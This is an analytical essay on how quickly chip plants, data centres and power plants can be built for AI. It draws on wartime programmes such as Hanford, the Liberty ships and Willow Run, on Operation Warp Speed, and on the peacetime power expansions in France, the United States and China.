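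Epoch's projections can't show whether build times are changing, because Epoch often assumes that later buildings will take as long as earlier ones. For example, it expects the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle in March 2028 because the first 16 took a year and ten months from a similar stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* provides a small, independent comparison from a site 20 km from Abilene. Crews there were still putting the roof on the first building more than eight months after clearing began, whereas Abilene's first shell was finished in six or seven months.

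Epoch also leaves out the many projects that never start. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction, says developers once claimed that nearly 600 projects totalling over 30 GW would open in 2026, but that only about 200, totalling around 10 GW, now look likely to. According to Archdesk, a construction software company, the property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in the main American markets fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020, to about 6 GW, and linked slower starts to permits, zoning and power.

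CBRE's figure leaves out places like Abilene and rural Louisiana, so it partly reflects developers moving to new areas where land and power are easier to get. If construction starts have also slowed across the country, fewer data centres will open in 2027 and 2028, even if each one takes no longer to build.

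## What wartime and emergency programmes achieved

In wars and epidemics, governments have paid more for speed than any company would. Their programmes come closest to showing how short lead times can get when money hardly matters. Most of the well-documented ones are American and date from the Second World War. Builders finished some projects several times faster than usual, but a few slow steps often delayed the rest, and some of the money went on things nobody used.

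### The B reactor at Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed either plutonium or enriched uranium. Du Pont built the B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. Nobody had built a reactor of this size before, so there is no normal construction time to compare it with. The Department of Energy's history of the project (2010) reports that in late 1942 Du Pont thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

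| Milestone | Date | Months since the site decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build at Hanford | 1 January 1943 | 0 |
| Work begins on the cooling-water plant | 27 August 1943 | 8 |
| Du Pont releases the reactor drawings | 4 October 1943 | 9 |
| Engineers stake out the reactor building | 10 October 1943 | 9 |
| Assembly of the reactor begins | February 1944 | 13 |
| Reactor complete | Mid-August 1944 | 19½ |
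| First chain reaction | 27 September 1944 | 21 |
| Full power | February 1945 | 25 |

Most of these dates are from OSTI's *100 Area*, a government history of the site. The first is from Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Robert S. Norris Interview* and the last is from Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June 1943 as the start of construction. Construction up to the first chain reaction took between 11½ and 16 months, depending on what counts as the start, and the full lead time was 25 months.

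Du Pont saved time at Hanford by starting before it had everything it needed. It began on the basis of an informal letter, about nine months before the September 1943 memorandum that set out the work, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Its engineers assumed that each reactor would produce 250,000 kilowatts of heat and sized the pumps and basins to match, so crews could start on the water supply before the reactor drawings were ready. Crews were already working on the B reactor's building when a pilot reactor designed for 1,000 kilowatts first ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1943.

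Workers had to build the reactor itself in sequence. They took about three months to finish the base and shields, one month to lay the graphite blocks, and two to install the pipes and wiring. These steps took six of the ten months between staking out the building and completing the reactor. Du Pont built two almost identical reactors alongside the first, and they were ready in late November 1944 and early February 1945.

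Workers were hard to find and keep, even though Hanford's population reached 50,000 in summer 1944. *The Manhattan Project*, another official history, links a large fall in turnover to higher pay, better services and places to spend free time. By September 1943 the normal week was six nine-hour days.

The reactor shut down a few hours after it started, because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons needed to keep it going. The physicists' original design had 1,500 tubes for uranium, but Du Pont's engineers had insisted on 2,004 as a safety margin, so the operators could overcome the xenon by loading more fuel. The extra tubes had made construction slower and more expensive, but they probably saved much more time and money, since without them Du Pont might have had to rebuild the reactor.

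### Several ways to enrich uranium

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. In November 1942, the Manhattan Project's leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, and decided to build full-scale plants for two others without building pilot plants first. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, had told his scientists that time was worth more than money and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out. If three methods each have an independent 50% chance of working in time, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But the plants competed for some of the same skilled workers and equipment, so their chances were not independent.

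The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used large magnets to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. In January 1943, Groves told the contractors that the first unit had to be running by July. They broke ground in February, and soon the designers could not draw blueprints fast enough for the builders. Copper was in short supply, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets. The army had no such substitute for electronic tubes and generators, which remained scarce.

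When the first unit started up in the autumn, its tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed some of these faults, though building one would also have taken months.

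The K-25 plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. Construction of its main building began in September 1943, before anyone had made a good enough barrier. Groves lowered the plant's target and ordered a crash programme to develop a suitable barrier. K-25 cost $500 million, nearly a quarter of the project's $2.2 billion. In 1944 Groves added a third enrichment method, which the navy had been developing with little help from him. The navy's own plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 into operation. The new plant could be built quickly partly because it used steam from K-25's almost finished power station.

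The three plants started out as alternatives, but each fell short on its own, so engineers used them together. Two of them supplied partly enriched uranium to the third, Y-12, which then produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 report, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that doing research and construction at the same time caused confusion and inefficiency in the plutonium programme. He expected a large share of the research results from 1943 and 1944 to go unused, at least for their original purpose. Some of that work was done to guard against problems that never appeared, and it looks wasteful only because the reactors worked.

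### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers from 1941. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of the standard type in four years. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, gives these figures for the four largest yards:

| Yard | Days to build the first ship | Days to build the last ship | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship |
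|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

Richmond also built one ship in seven days, but that was a publicity stunt. The yard's next fastest took 25.

The main change in method was prefabrication. Yards had traditionally assembled a ship piece by piece on the *way*, the berth from which it is launched. Liberty yards welded large sections elsewhere and lifted them onto the way by crane. The designers also accepted a slower ship by choosing an old type of steam engine, because the makers of modern turbines were busy with warships.

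In the earlier example of a builder who starts one site a month, a shorter lead time brings only a one-time gain. A shipyard can gain more, because it cannot start another ship until a slipway is free. For example, a yard with 16 slipways that kept each ship on its slipway for 100 days could start about 58 ships a year. If it cut that time to 25 days, it could start about 234.

Economists have often used Liberty ships as evidence that people get faster with practice. In earlier studies, labour hours per ship fell by 12–24% each time the total number of ships a yard had built doubled. Thompson found government records suggesting that much of the fall had other causes.

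Calship's equipment grew along with its experience. In early 1941, the government approved $9.1 million for the yard's first 14 ways, about a third of what it eventually authorised. Later money paid for bigger cranes, more welding equipment and larger prefabrication areas. The total authorised rose almost in step with the number of ships built, so researchers without data on equipment would mistake gains from equipment for gains from practice. The government approved the major additions when it ordered more ships, so they were not simply a result of what the yard had learned.

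The first ships also took longer to build because the yards were unfinished. In January 1942, workers at a yard in Maine were building four ships with only three of the seven planned cranes in operation. A senior official told Congress that a new yard took about a year to build and get properly into production. Thompson estimated that perhaps half of the wartime growth in productivity came from moving beyond the first dozen or so ships.

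Building faster sometimes also lowered quality. In January 1943 the tanker Schenectady, one day old, split in two while moored in calm water. By June 1946 about 15% of the Liberty fleet had developed serious cracks. Some welders, who earned bonuses for fast work, filled joints with loose metal and covered it with a thin weld. At Calship, the ships that took fewer labour hours were more likely to crack. For ships begun before May 1943, the estimated risk rose from almost zero for the slowest to nearly one in three for the fastest. Design changes then cut the risk for the fastest to about one in ten.

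The 1997 draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* concluded that learning explained almost none of the productivity growth at Calship. The published version (Thompson, 2001) is more cautious. It reports that estimates of learning change when data on equipment are included, and that yards gained part of their speed by lowering quality. A government that wanted ships quickly in 1942 could therefore get much of the improvement by buying equipment, without waiting for workers to gain experience.

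### Willow Run and other aircraft plants

Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941 and planned to make a bomber every hour. By the end of 1942 the plant had delivered only 56. It did not reach the planned rate until spring 1944, three years after groundbreaking. A chip plant in Taiwan can take only slightly longer, 39 months, to go from permits to full output.

The building went up quickly, so construction was not the main cause of the delay. Ford had made expensive steel tools for mass production, as it did for cars, and had to alter them whenever the air force changed the design. It also struggled to find workers, because few people lived near the plant and newcomers had too little housing. Once it was running well, Willow Run made more bombers than any other American plant, about 8,700 in all, including kits for assembly elsewhere.

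Total aircraft production grew faster than most experts had thought possible. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and American factories made about twice that number in 1944 alone. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, monthly output grew about 3.5 times, while labour and factory space grew about 2.5 times. The number of planes produced per unit of labour and space therefore rose by about 40%, and many of those planes were larger.

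Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, examined whether the rush of orders caused this improvement. The government gave more orders to plants that were already good at making planes, so a simple comparison would mislead. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a plant was run. When the air force needed more bombers and fewer trainers, for example, bomber plants got more orders whether or not they were efficient. He predicted each production line's orders from the output of similar aircraft at all the other plants.

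The discussion paper *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) estimates that, on average, a 1% increase in orders raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. An earlier set of slides with the same title (Ilzetzki, 2021) gave a fifth of a percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method. If the higher figure held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise productivity by about 26%, and the plant would need only 59% more labour and factory space to fill them. Most of the extra output would still come from more people and buildings. Spending on new buildings produced usable floor space about nine months later.

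After the same increase in orders, productivity grew 60–100% more at plants that were already using their workers and equipment heavily than at plants with spare capacity. Plants with spare capacity could add a shift, while those that were nearly full had to find better methods and were more likely to adopt assembly lines. The nearly full plants also subcontracted about 10% of their working hours and were better at keeping absenteeism down. Ilzetzki did not find the same increase in subcontracting at plants with spare capacity.

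The busy plants were not chosen at random, so they could have differed from the others in other ways. They were older, for instance, but the result held when Ilzetzki adjusted for age. The bigger question is whether other industries have as much room to improve. Before the war, workers built planes almost by hand, even though the car industry had used assembly lines for decades. Even at the busiest point of the war, the typical aircraft plant used its equipment for only about half the available hours.

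### Machine tools and synthetic rubber

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, limited American rearmament early on because almost every weapons factory needed them. Their role was similar to that of ASML's lithography machines in chipmaking. Machine-tool makers also had good reason to be wary of a boom, because their sales had fallen from about $185 million in 1929 to $22 million in 1932.

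Tool output grew from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, nearly doubling each year. The makers added shifts and hired subcontractors. The government set priorities among buyers and, from 1941, also ordered tools itself, paid in advance and passed them on to weapons factories. This let makers start work before they had private buyers, as with the guarantees in the turbine example. By 1944 the weapons factories had most of the tools they needed, and output collapsed by more than half, as the makers had feared.

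ASML plans to grow by 30% in 2027, far more slowly than the machine tool industry grew in wartime. But a couple of hundred companies made machine tools, many had idle capacity left from the Depression, and ordinary engineering firms could make some of the parts. ASML and its mirror supplier have no such reserves.

Synthetic rubber needed a new industry. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber. American output of synthetic rubber then grew as follows, in rounded figures:

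| Year | Output (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 232,000 |
| 1944 | 763,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 |

US output of synthetic rubber was very small in the programme's first year and grew tenfold in the second, as would be expected if plants take a fixed time to build. The government paid for about 50 plants at once and had companies share their patents and use a common recipe. German chemists had invented this type of rubber around 1930, so the Americans did not have to wait for a discovery.

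Butadiene was the hardest ingredient of synthetic rubber to obtain. Companies could make it cheaply from petroleum, but those plants were complicated and used equipment that refineries also needed to make aviation fuel. The government therefore backed a second method, which used grain alcohol. It was more expensive, but the plants were ready sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944. In the meantime, the country used up its rubber stockpile and rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres. Without those measures, it would probably have run short of rubber before the plants opened.

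### Operation Warp Speed

A new vaccine has usually taken about ten years to develop. The fastest before 2020, against mumps, took about four. In 2020, American regulators authorised a vaccine against COVID-19 eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020, supported six vaccines based on three technologies. It paid for factories, equipment and doses while trials were still running, so that companies could deliver as soon as a vaccine was approved. The government would lose the money if a vaccine failed, a risk companies would rarely take themselves because most experimental vaccines fail.

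The programme cost well over $10 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion in total, so ending the pandemic even a few days sooner could have repaid the programme's cost.

This speed depended on more than money. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. The first two successful vaccines used messenger RNA, and a factory that makes one messenger RNA vaccine can make another with much the same equipment, so companies could prepare production before they knew the final trial results. They also converted existing factories and hired outside manufacturers, which was quicker than building everything new. The government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to put the companies' supply orders ahead of others.

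The trials still took time. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. They got results quickly partly because infections were rising fast that autumn, which did not depend on funding.

Manufacturing fell short of the programme's target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Workers at a Baltimore factory making two vaccines contaminated one with ingredients of the other, spoiling about 15 million doses. Three of the six vaccines either came too late for the main American vaccination campaign or never won approval in the United States.

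### Emergency programmes that were late

Famous programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. In the First World War, the American government built the world's largest shipyard at Hog Island, near Philadelphia. Work began in September 1917. The yard had 50 slipways for assembling ships from parts made elsewhere, much as the Liberty yards later did. It delivered 122 ships in all, the first in December 1918, three weeks after the war ended.

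Builders had more time in the Second World War than in the First. Crews started building the Calship yard eleven months before the attack on Pearl Harbor and Willow Run eight months before it. Many aircraft makers had been expanding since 1939 or 1940 to fill British and French orders. Some of the seemingly miraculous production of 1942 and 1943 therefore came from decisions made before the United States entered the war. If American involvement had lasted only 19 months, as it did in the First World War, Willow Run might be remembered mainly as an expensive failure.

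Scherner and Streb (2017), in *“Armament miracle” during World War II*, also find a long build-up behind what looks like a sudden jump in German weapons production. They examined audits of six companies and found that, in aircraft at least, the important reforms came before the war. Albert Speer, who usually gets the credit for the rapid growth, became armaments minister only in 1942. The government had replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices in 1937 and limited the number of aircraft types in 1938. Output then grew steadily as the companies gained experience and expanded. Scherner and Streb give learning more credit than Thompson does.

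Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected a much broader sample of more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule. A 2014 study of 245 large dams by Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and others found that eight in ten were late and that the average dam took 44% longer than planned. With the same overrun, a chip plant planned for 36 months would take about 52.

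A project can finish late and still be built quickly, however. Y-12 was four months behind a schedule that had shocked its contractors, yet its first four units were working together 14 months after groundbreaking. Flyvbjerg's figures compare projects with their own plans, so they measure optimism more than how fast anyone could build. They are a good reason to distrust the opening dates that companies announce for chip plants and data centres, but they don't refute the wartime records.

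His data also suggest that projects made of many identical parts tend to have smaller overruns. Solar farms, which are built this way, have some of the smallest, while nuclear power plants have some of the largest. A data centre campus with eight copies of one building is more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant. A chip plant is harder to classify because its cleanroom has many repeated connections, but the plant has to work as a whole.

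### What carries over to chip plants and data centres

A government at war can take workers and materials from other uses, which companies today cannot do. The United States stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, which freed factories, steel and experienced managers for weapons. Government purchases rose from 9% of national output at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. The $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 is a little over 2% of American output. The economy could spare much more than that, but AI companies have to outbid other employers for electricians.

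The government could still use the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for transformers or turbines. That would add capacity only if the suppliers also expanded, as the machine tool makers did.

Wartime factories also gained a lot from adding shifts. Chip plants already run around the clock, so TSMC has much less unused time than an aircraft maker had in 1941. Chip plants under pressure may still find better methods, as the busiest aircraft plants did. Construction sites and suppliers that work a single shift have more to gain from adding shifts.

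Lowering quality to save time does less harm in some projects than in others. A Liberty ship that might crack was still worth having in 1942. A company can train AI models in a data centre that occasionally loses power. xAI accepted temporary generators so that it could open its data centre sooner. But a chip plant that skipped some of its cleaning or testing could ruin three months of wafers before anyone noticed.

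The wartime method of repeating a working design also suits chip plants. The Liberty yards, the rubber plants and the second and third Hanford reactors were all built this way, and TSMC can do the same when it builds another plant for a process it already runs elsewhere. Developing a new manufacturing process is more like K-25, where the builders could finish the walls but had to wait for the barrier. Extra money could pay for several research teams to work on the problem at once, but it would not guarantee that any of them solved it by a given date.

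For chips, the most useful lesson may be to build before demand is certain, which can be done in peacetime. The building accounts for less than a fifth of the cost of a chip plant. A government or a group of chip buyers could pay for several empty buildings, with permits and utilities, and order tools only when demand was clear. On the American figures, this could remove up to 38 months of permits, design and construction from the wait, leaving tool delivery, installation and ramp-up. Some buildings might stand empty for years, as Intel's Fab 42 did, and new tools might require alterations. Tool makers would also need guarantees, or the buildings would be ready long before the tools.

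## How fast countries have expanded power capacity in peacetime

Wartime rushes last a few years, and the government pays for them almost regardless of cost. An AI build-out would have to go on for longer, and its investors expect a return. Three peacetime expansions of electricity supply resemble it more closely: French nuclear reactors after 1974, American gas plants around 2000, and nearly every kind of power plant in China today. This table compares each country's largest addition in one year with the capacity it already had:

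| Expansion | Peak year | Capacity added | Capacity a year earlier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, nuclear | 1981 | 7.3 GW | 63 GW | 11.5% |
| United States, nearly all gas | 2002 | 58 GW | 848 GW | 6.8% |
| China, all types | 2025 | About 540 GW | 3,350 GW | 16% |
| China, coal and other thermal plants only | 2025 | About 95 GW | 3,350 GW | 2.8% |

By this measure, AI companies don't need an unusual amount of power. Goldman Sachs's forecast for data centres in the United States implies about 17 GW of extra demand a year, or 1.3% of the country's roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity. Altman's gigawatt a week would be 4%. The 66 GW that Patel and Dean project for 2030 would be 5%, even if companies built all of it in the United States.

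But the totals don't show what kind of plant a country can build. American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, most of it solar panels and batteries. Only about 6 GW was gas, roughly a tenth of the gas capacity they added in 2002.

### France after 1974

In 1974, after the price of oil had risen steeply, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order about 13 GW of reactors within two years. The buyer was Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity monopoly. The dates in IAEA's *France tables*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, give these totals for EDF's pressurised water reactors, the type it had chosen:

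| Year | Reactors started | Reactors connected to the grid | Capacity connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1975 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 GW |
| 1978 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 GW |
| 1979 | 9 | 2 | 1.8 GW |
| 1980 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 GW |
| 1981 | 2 | 8 | 7.3 GW |
| 1982 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 GW |
| 1983 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 GW |
| 1984 | 3 | 6 | 6.3 GW |
| 1985 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 GW |
| 1986 | 0 | 5 | 6.2 GW |
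| 1987 | 0 | 4 | 4.8 GW |

EDF started building 13 reactors in 1974 and 1975, and 11 of them first delivered power in 1980 or 1981. Until then, France added only the few reactors it had ordered before the plan. Completions then more than tripled in a single year, much as the fixed time-to-build model predicts. EDF had 33 reactors under construction at the end of 1979, and it connected 40 to the grid from 1980 to 1987, an average of five a year.

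EDF could run so many projects at once partly because they were so alike. It built 34 reactors of about 900 MW, based on a design that the American company Westinghouse had already tested, before moving to larger ones. According to Marcel Boiteux, EDF's former head, the company kept clever ideas for improvements on file for the next series and changed nothing in the current one (quoted in Grubler 2009, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*).

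A single large buyer also made it easier for suppliers to invest. EDF ordered reactors in batches, and the reactor maker Framatome had opened two large factories by 1975. EDF's own engineers managed the construction sites, so the company kept what it learned from each one. A small group of officials made the main decisions, and public opposition never slowed the programme much.

French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, while those in a large American sample took 108. More than three-quarters of the French reactors took less than seven years, compared with only about a third of the American ones. American utilities ordered many different designs, and regulators changed the rules during construction. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactors already under construction had to meet new safety requirements. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that these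 reactors had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. St. Lucie-2 in Florida shows that the delays were avoidable, since it was also under construction at the time of the accident and was finished in six years.

In France, EDF built many more reactors at once with almost no increase in the time each one took. The average build time for the three series of 900 MW reactors was 63, 65 and then 67 months, so repeating a design did not make the reactors faster to build.

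France built this quickly but ended up with more capacity than it needed. In 1973 official planners expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but it used about 300 in 1985 and 430 in 2000. By the early 1980s, EDF's debt was nearly twice its annual revenue. EDF exported the surplus and encouraged people to install electric heating. A private company with that much debt and unsold output might have gone bankrupt, so the state in effect gave EDF the kind of guarantee that persuades suppliers to build before demand is certain.

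### The dispute over French costs

In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler argued that the programme showed "negative learning by doing", in which reactors got more expensive as the builders gained experience. He had EDF's total spending for each year but not the cost of each reactor, so he used a model to estimate it. In 2012 the French national audit office published construction costs for pairs of reactors, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them to check his results in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012).

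This table gives costs per kilowatt for each series. The build times and the costs in francs are from Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, and the costs in euros are averages of the audit office's figures:

| Series | Number built | Size | Average build time | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs) | Audit office (2010 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 MW | 63 months | 4,900 | €870 |
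| CP1 | 18 | 900 MW | 65 months | 5,500 | €1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 MW | 67 months | 6,500 | €1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 78 months | 6,900 | €1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 90 months | 8,400 | €1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 | €1,440 |

The last series of reactors cost 2.2 to 2.7 times as much as the first by Grubler's estimates, but about 1.7 times as much by the audit office's. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the two sources agreed on the cost of the early reactors and that Grubler had overestimated the cost of the later ones.

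Interest probably explains some of the gap. Grubler's total for the programme includes interest during construction, while the audit office's figures are *overnight costs*, which exclude it. If a builder spends evenly and pays 5% a year, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months and 32% to one that takes 126 months. The slower reactor therefore costs 15% more even if the work itself costs the same. That is much too little to explain the whole gap.

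Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus then looked beyond France, collecting overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States and fell steadily in South Korea, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of them worked. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive.

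Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed this in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objecting that overnight costs omit the expense of long construction times. They also argued that the French audit figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that the programme's full cost with interest was €106 billion, not €73 billion. South Korea was the only country in the data where costs had fallen since about 1970, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

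Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused different things, such as changes in actual costs over time and overruns against the original estimates. The distinction is valid, because a reactor can cost more than its owner expected and still be cheaper than the one before. But Koomey and colleagues are right that any estimate of what it costs to build quickly has to include interest. Neither side disputes that the last French reactors cost more than the first.

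Haste does not seem to be the main reason costs rose. EDF built fastest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and costs kept rising after it cut its orders. The best evidence that haste raised costs is the step from CP0 to CP1, when EDF went from starting one or two reactors a year to as many as nine. The design was much the same, but the cost per kilowatt rose by 12% on Grubler's estimates and 22% on the audit office's. Even if haste caused all of that increase, it was modest given how much more capacity EDF was building.

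Grubler blames most of the later increase on design changes. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the state nuclear agency wanted its own design. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also mainly blame larger, more complex reactors, but they found some savings from repetition. In their estimates, each earlier reactor of the same type was associated with a 0.6% lower cost, and each earlier one of the same size with a further 0.5% reduction. But each earlier French reactor of any kind was associated with a 1.2% higher cost, which cancels out the saving. Repeating a design may have stopped costs from rising, but there is little evidence that it reduced them.

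### The American gas boom

In the late 1990s, several American states let independent companies compete with utilities to generate electricity. Gas was cheap, and these companies could borrow easily. They could build a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, in about two years for $500–600 per kilowatt, or about $1,000 in today's money. American generating capacity, after subtracting the plants that closed, grew as follows:

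| Year | Net growth |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 10 GW |
| 2000 | 26 GW |
| 2001 | 37 GW |
| 2002 | 57 GW |
| 2003 | 43 GW |
| 2004 | 15 GW |

The annual increase in capacity more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. Turbine makers had to expand just as fast, and revenue at the power division of General Electric, the largest supplier, rose from about $10 billion in 1999 to about $20 billion in 2001. Some of the added revenue came from servicing and higher prices, so the number of turbines may not have doubled. Even so, the division grew much faster than the roughly 14% a year that its successor, GE Vernova, plans between 2027 and 2030.

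The boom ended quickly because many companies had planned for the same growth in demand. Electricity prices fell, gas became more expensive, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in late 2001 made lenders nervous. Developers cancelled orders for turbines or tried to sell ones they had never installed. Three of the largest independent generators, NRG, Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005.

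In the mid-2000s the new combined-cycle plants ran at only about a third of capacity. They became useful later, when shale drilling made gas cheap and utilities began closing coal plants. Building too early therefore hurt investors much more than the country, which got a large reserve of power plants at their expense.

General Electric came through the slump better than its customers. It collected large cancellation fees and earned money for decades by servicing the turbines it had sold. But a second slump came in 2017, when General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business and Siemens announced nearly 7,000, mostly in divisions that served power plants.

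The manufacturers' executives often cite this history to explain why they are expanding carefully. They say they want large payments before they reserve a place in the queue, prefer adding machines and shifts at existing factories to building new ones, and want customers besides data centres. These precautions are sensible for a supplier, but they lengthen the current queue. Executives also have a financial reason to sound cautious, because a shortage lets them charge more.

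### China since 2024

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, including 54 GW of thermal plants, most of which burn coal. In 2025 its capacity grew by about 540 GW, about 95 GW of it from thermal plants. In early 2026 the country's power industry association expected growth to slow to about the 2024 level, with more than 400 GW added that year, at least 300 GW of it from wind, solar and other renewable sources.

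Most of this capacity runs only when there is enough sun or wind. China added around 435 GW of solar and wind power in 2025, which will produce about 70 GW on average over a year. That average is still four times the yearly increase that Goldman Sachs expects in American data centre demand.

Typical build times and costs vary a lot by type of plant:

| Type of plant | Build time | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|
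| Solar farm | Under a year | About $500–600 |
| Coal plant | 2–3 years | About $500–600 |
| Nuclear plant of a familiar design | 5–6 years | About $2,300 |

China's solar companies can also speed up sharply to meet a deadline. In May 2025, just before less generous pricing rules took effect, they connected 93 GW, more than the capacity of France's nuclear fleet. In June they connected only about 14 GW. Many of the May projects would have opened later anyway, so the deadline mainly brought completions forward.

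Permits seem to matter most for the number of plants that companies start in China, though it is hard to say how much each of the country's advantages contributes. After power shortages in 2021, provincial governments approved more than 100 GW of coal plants in each of 2022 and 2023. China opened about 30 GW of coal plants in 2024 and nearly 80 GW in 2025, two to three years after those approvals. A shortage of permits can also hold back construction. China connected only about 4 GW of nuclear power in 2024, largely because the central government had approved few reactors several years earlier. It has since approved ten or eleven a year, which should bring about 12 GW a year into service around 2030.

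Once a project has approval, suppliers and workers probably matter more. China makes most of the world's solar panels and has three large manufacturers of boilers and steam turbines. Coal plants also don't need the gas turbine blades that are scarce elsewhere. Construction crews move from one project to the next, and a long slump in housebuilding has left many other workers looking for jobs.

A familiar design saves several years when building a nuclear plant. Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* reports that seven of the reactors that opened worldwide in a single year were one Chinese model, the CPR-1000. It is based on the French 900 MW reactors, so China benefited from EDF's decision to standardise. Chinese companies took about nine years when they built two unfamiliar foreign designs, even though they had the same workers, suppliers and permit system.

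### Starting again after a pause

Both of those foreign designs were also built in a country that had almost stopped building reactors. The American one, Westinghouse's AP1000, went into the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The French one, known as the EPR, went into the third reactor at Flamanville in Normandy. These are the times from the first concrete to the grid connection:

| Design | In China | In a country restarting |
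|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1: 9 years | Vogtle 3: 10 years |
| EPR | Taishan 1: 9 years | Flamanville 3: 17 years |

Vogtle's owners expected its two new reactors to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 at a cost of more than $35 billion, or about $16,000 per kilowatt. The builders had begun before the detailed design was complete. Factory-made sections arrived late and with faults, and many of the workers had never built to nuclear standards. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it that year after spending about $9 billion.

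Most of the delay at Vogtle 3 probably came from its new design, because it took only about a tenth longer to build than Sanmen 1. People often use Vogtle to show what happens when a country loses its construction experience, but inexperience may have affected the cost more than the schedule, since thousands of workers have to be paid while they wait for parts or redo work.

Flamanville is better evidence that a pause causes delay. EDF began building this reactor in 2007, having started none since 1991, and took twice as long as the Chinese builders at Taishan. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) gives the original plan as 54 months and €3.2 billion, and the eventual cost as more than €23 billion. Enerdata reports EDF's figure of €13.2 billion, excluding interest. Grubler wondered in 2009, when the project was a year late, whether French engineers had lost some of the necessary skills.

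EDF foresaw this danger, so when it cut its orders in the 1980s, it spread the remaining ones over more years to keep its suppliers and engineers employed. This made each reactor slower to build and probably more expensive, and it only postponed the gap. France now wants six more reactors of a revised design. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) describes a plan to build them by 2035, but EDF has since moved the first opening to 2038.

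The benefit of restarting reactor construction comes only if a country keeps building. China began more reactors of the Sanmen type in 2022 and planned to finish them in about five years. American officials say the second reactor at Vogtle was considerably cheaper than the first because the crews had learned from their mistakes. When those crews finished, no other American project was ready to hire them, so many went into other kinds of work.

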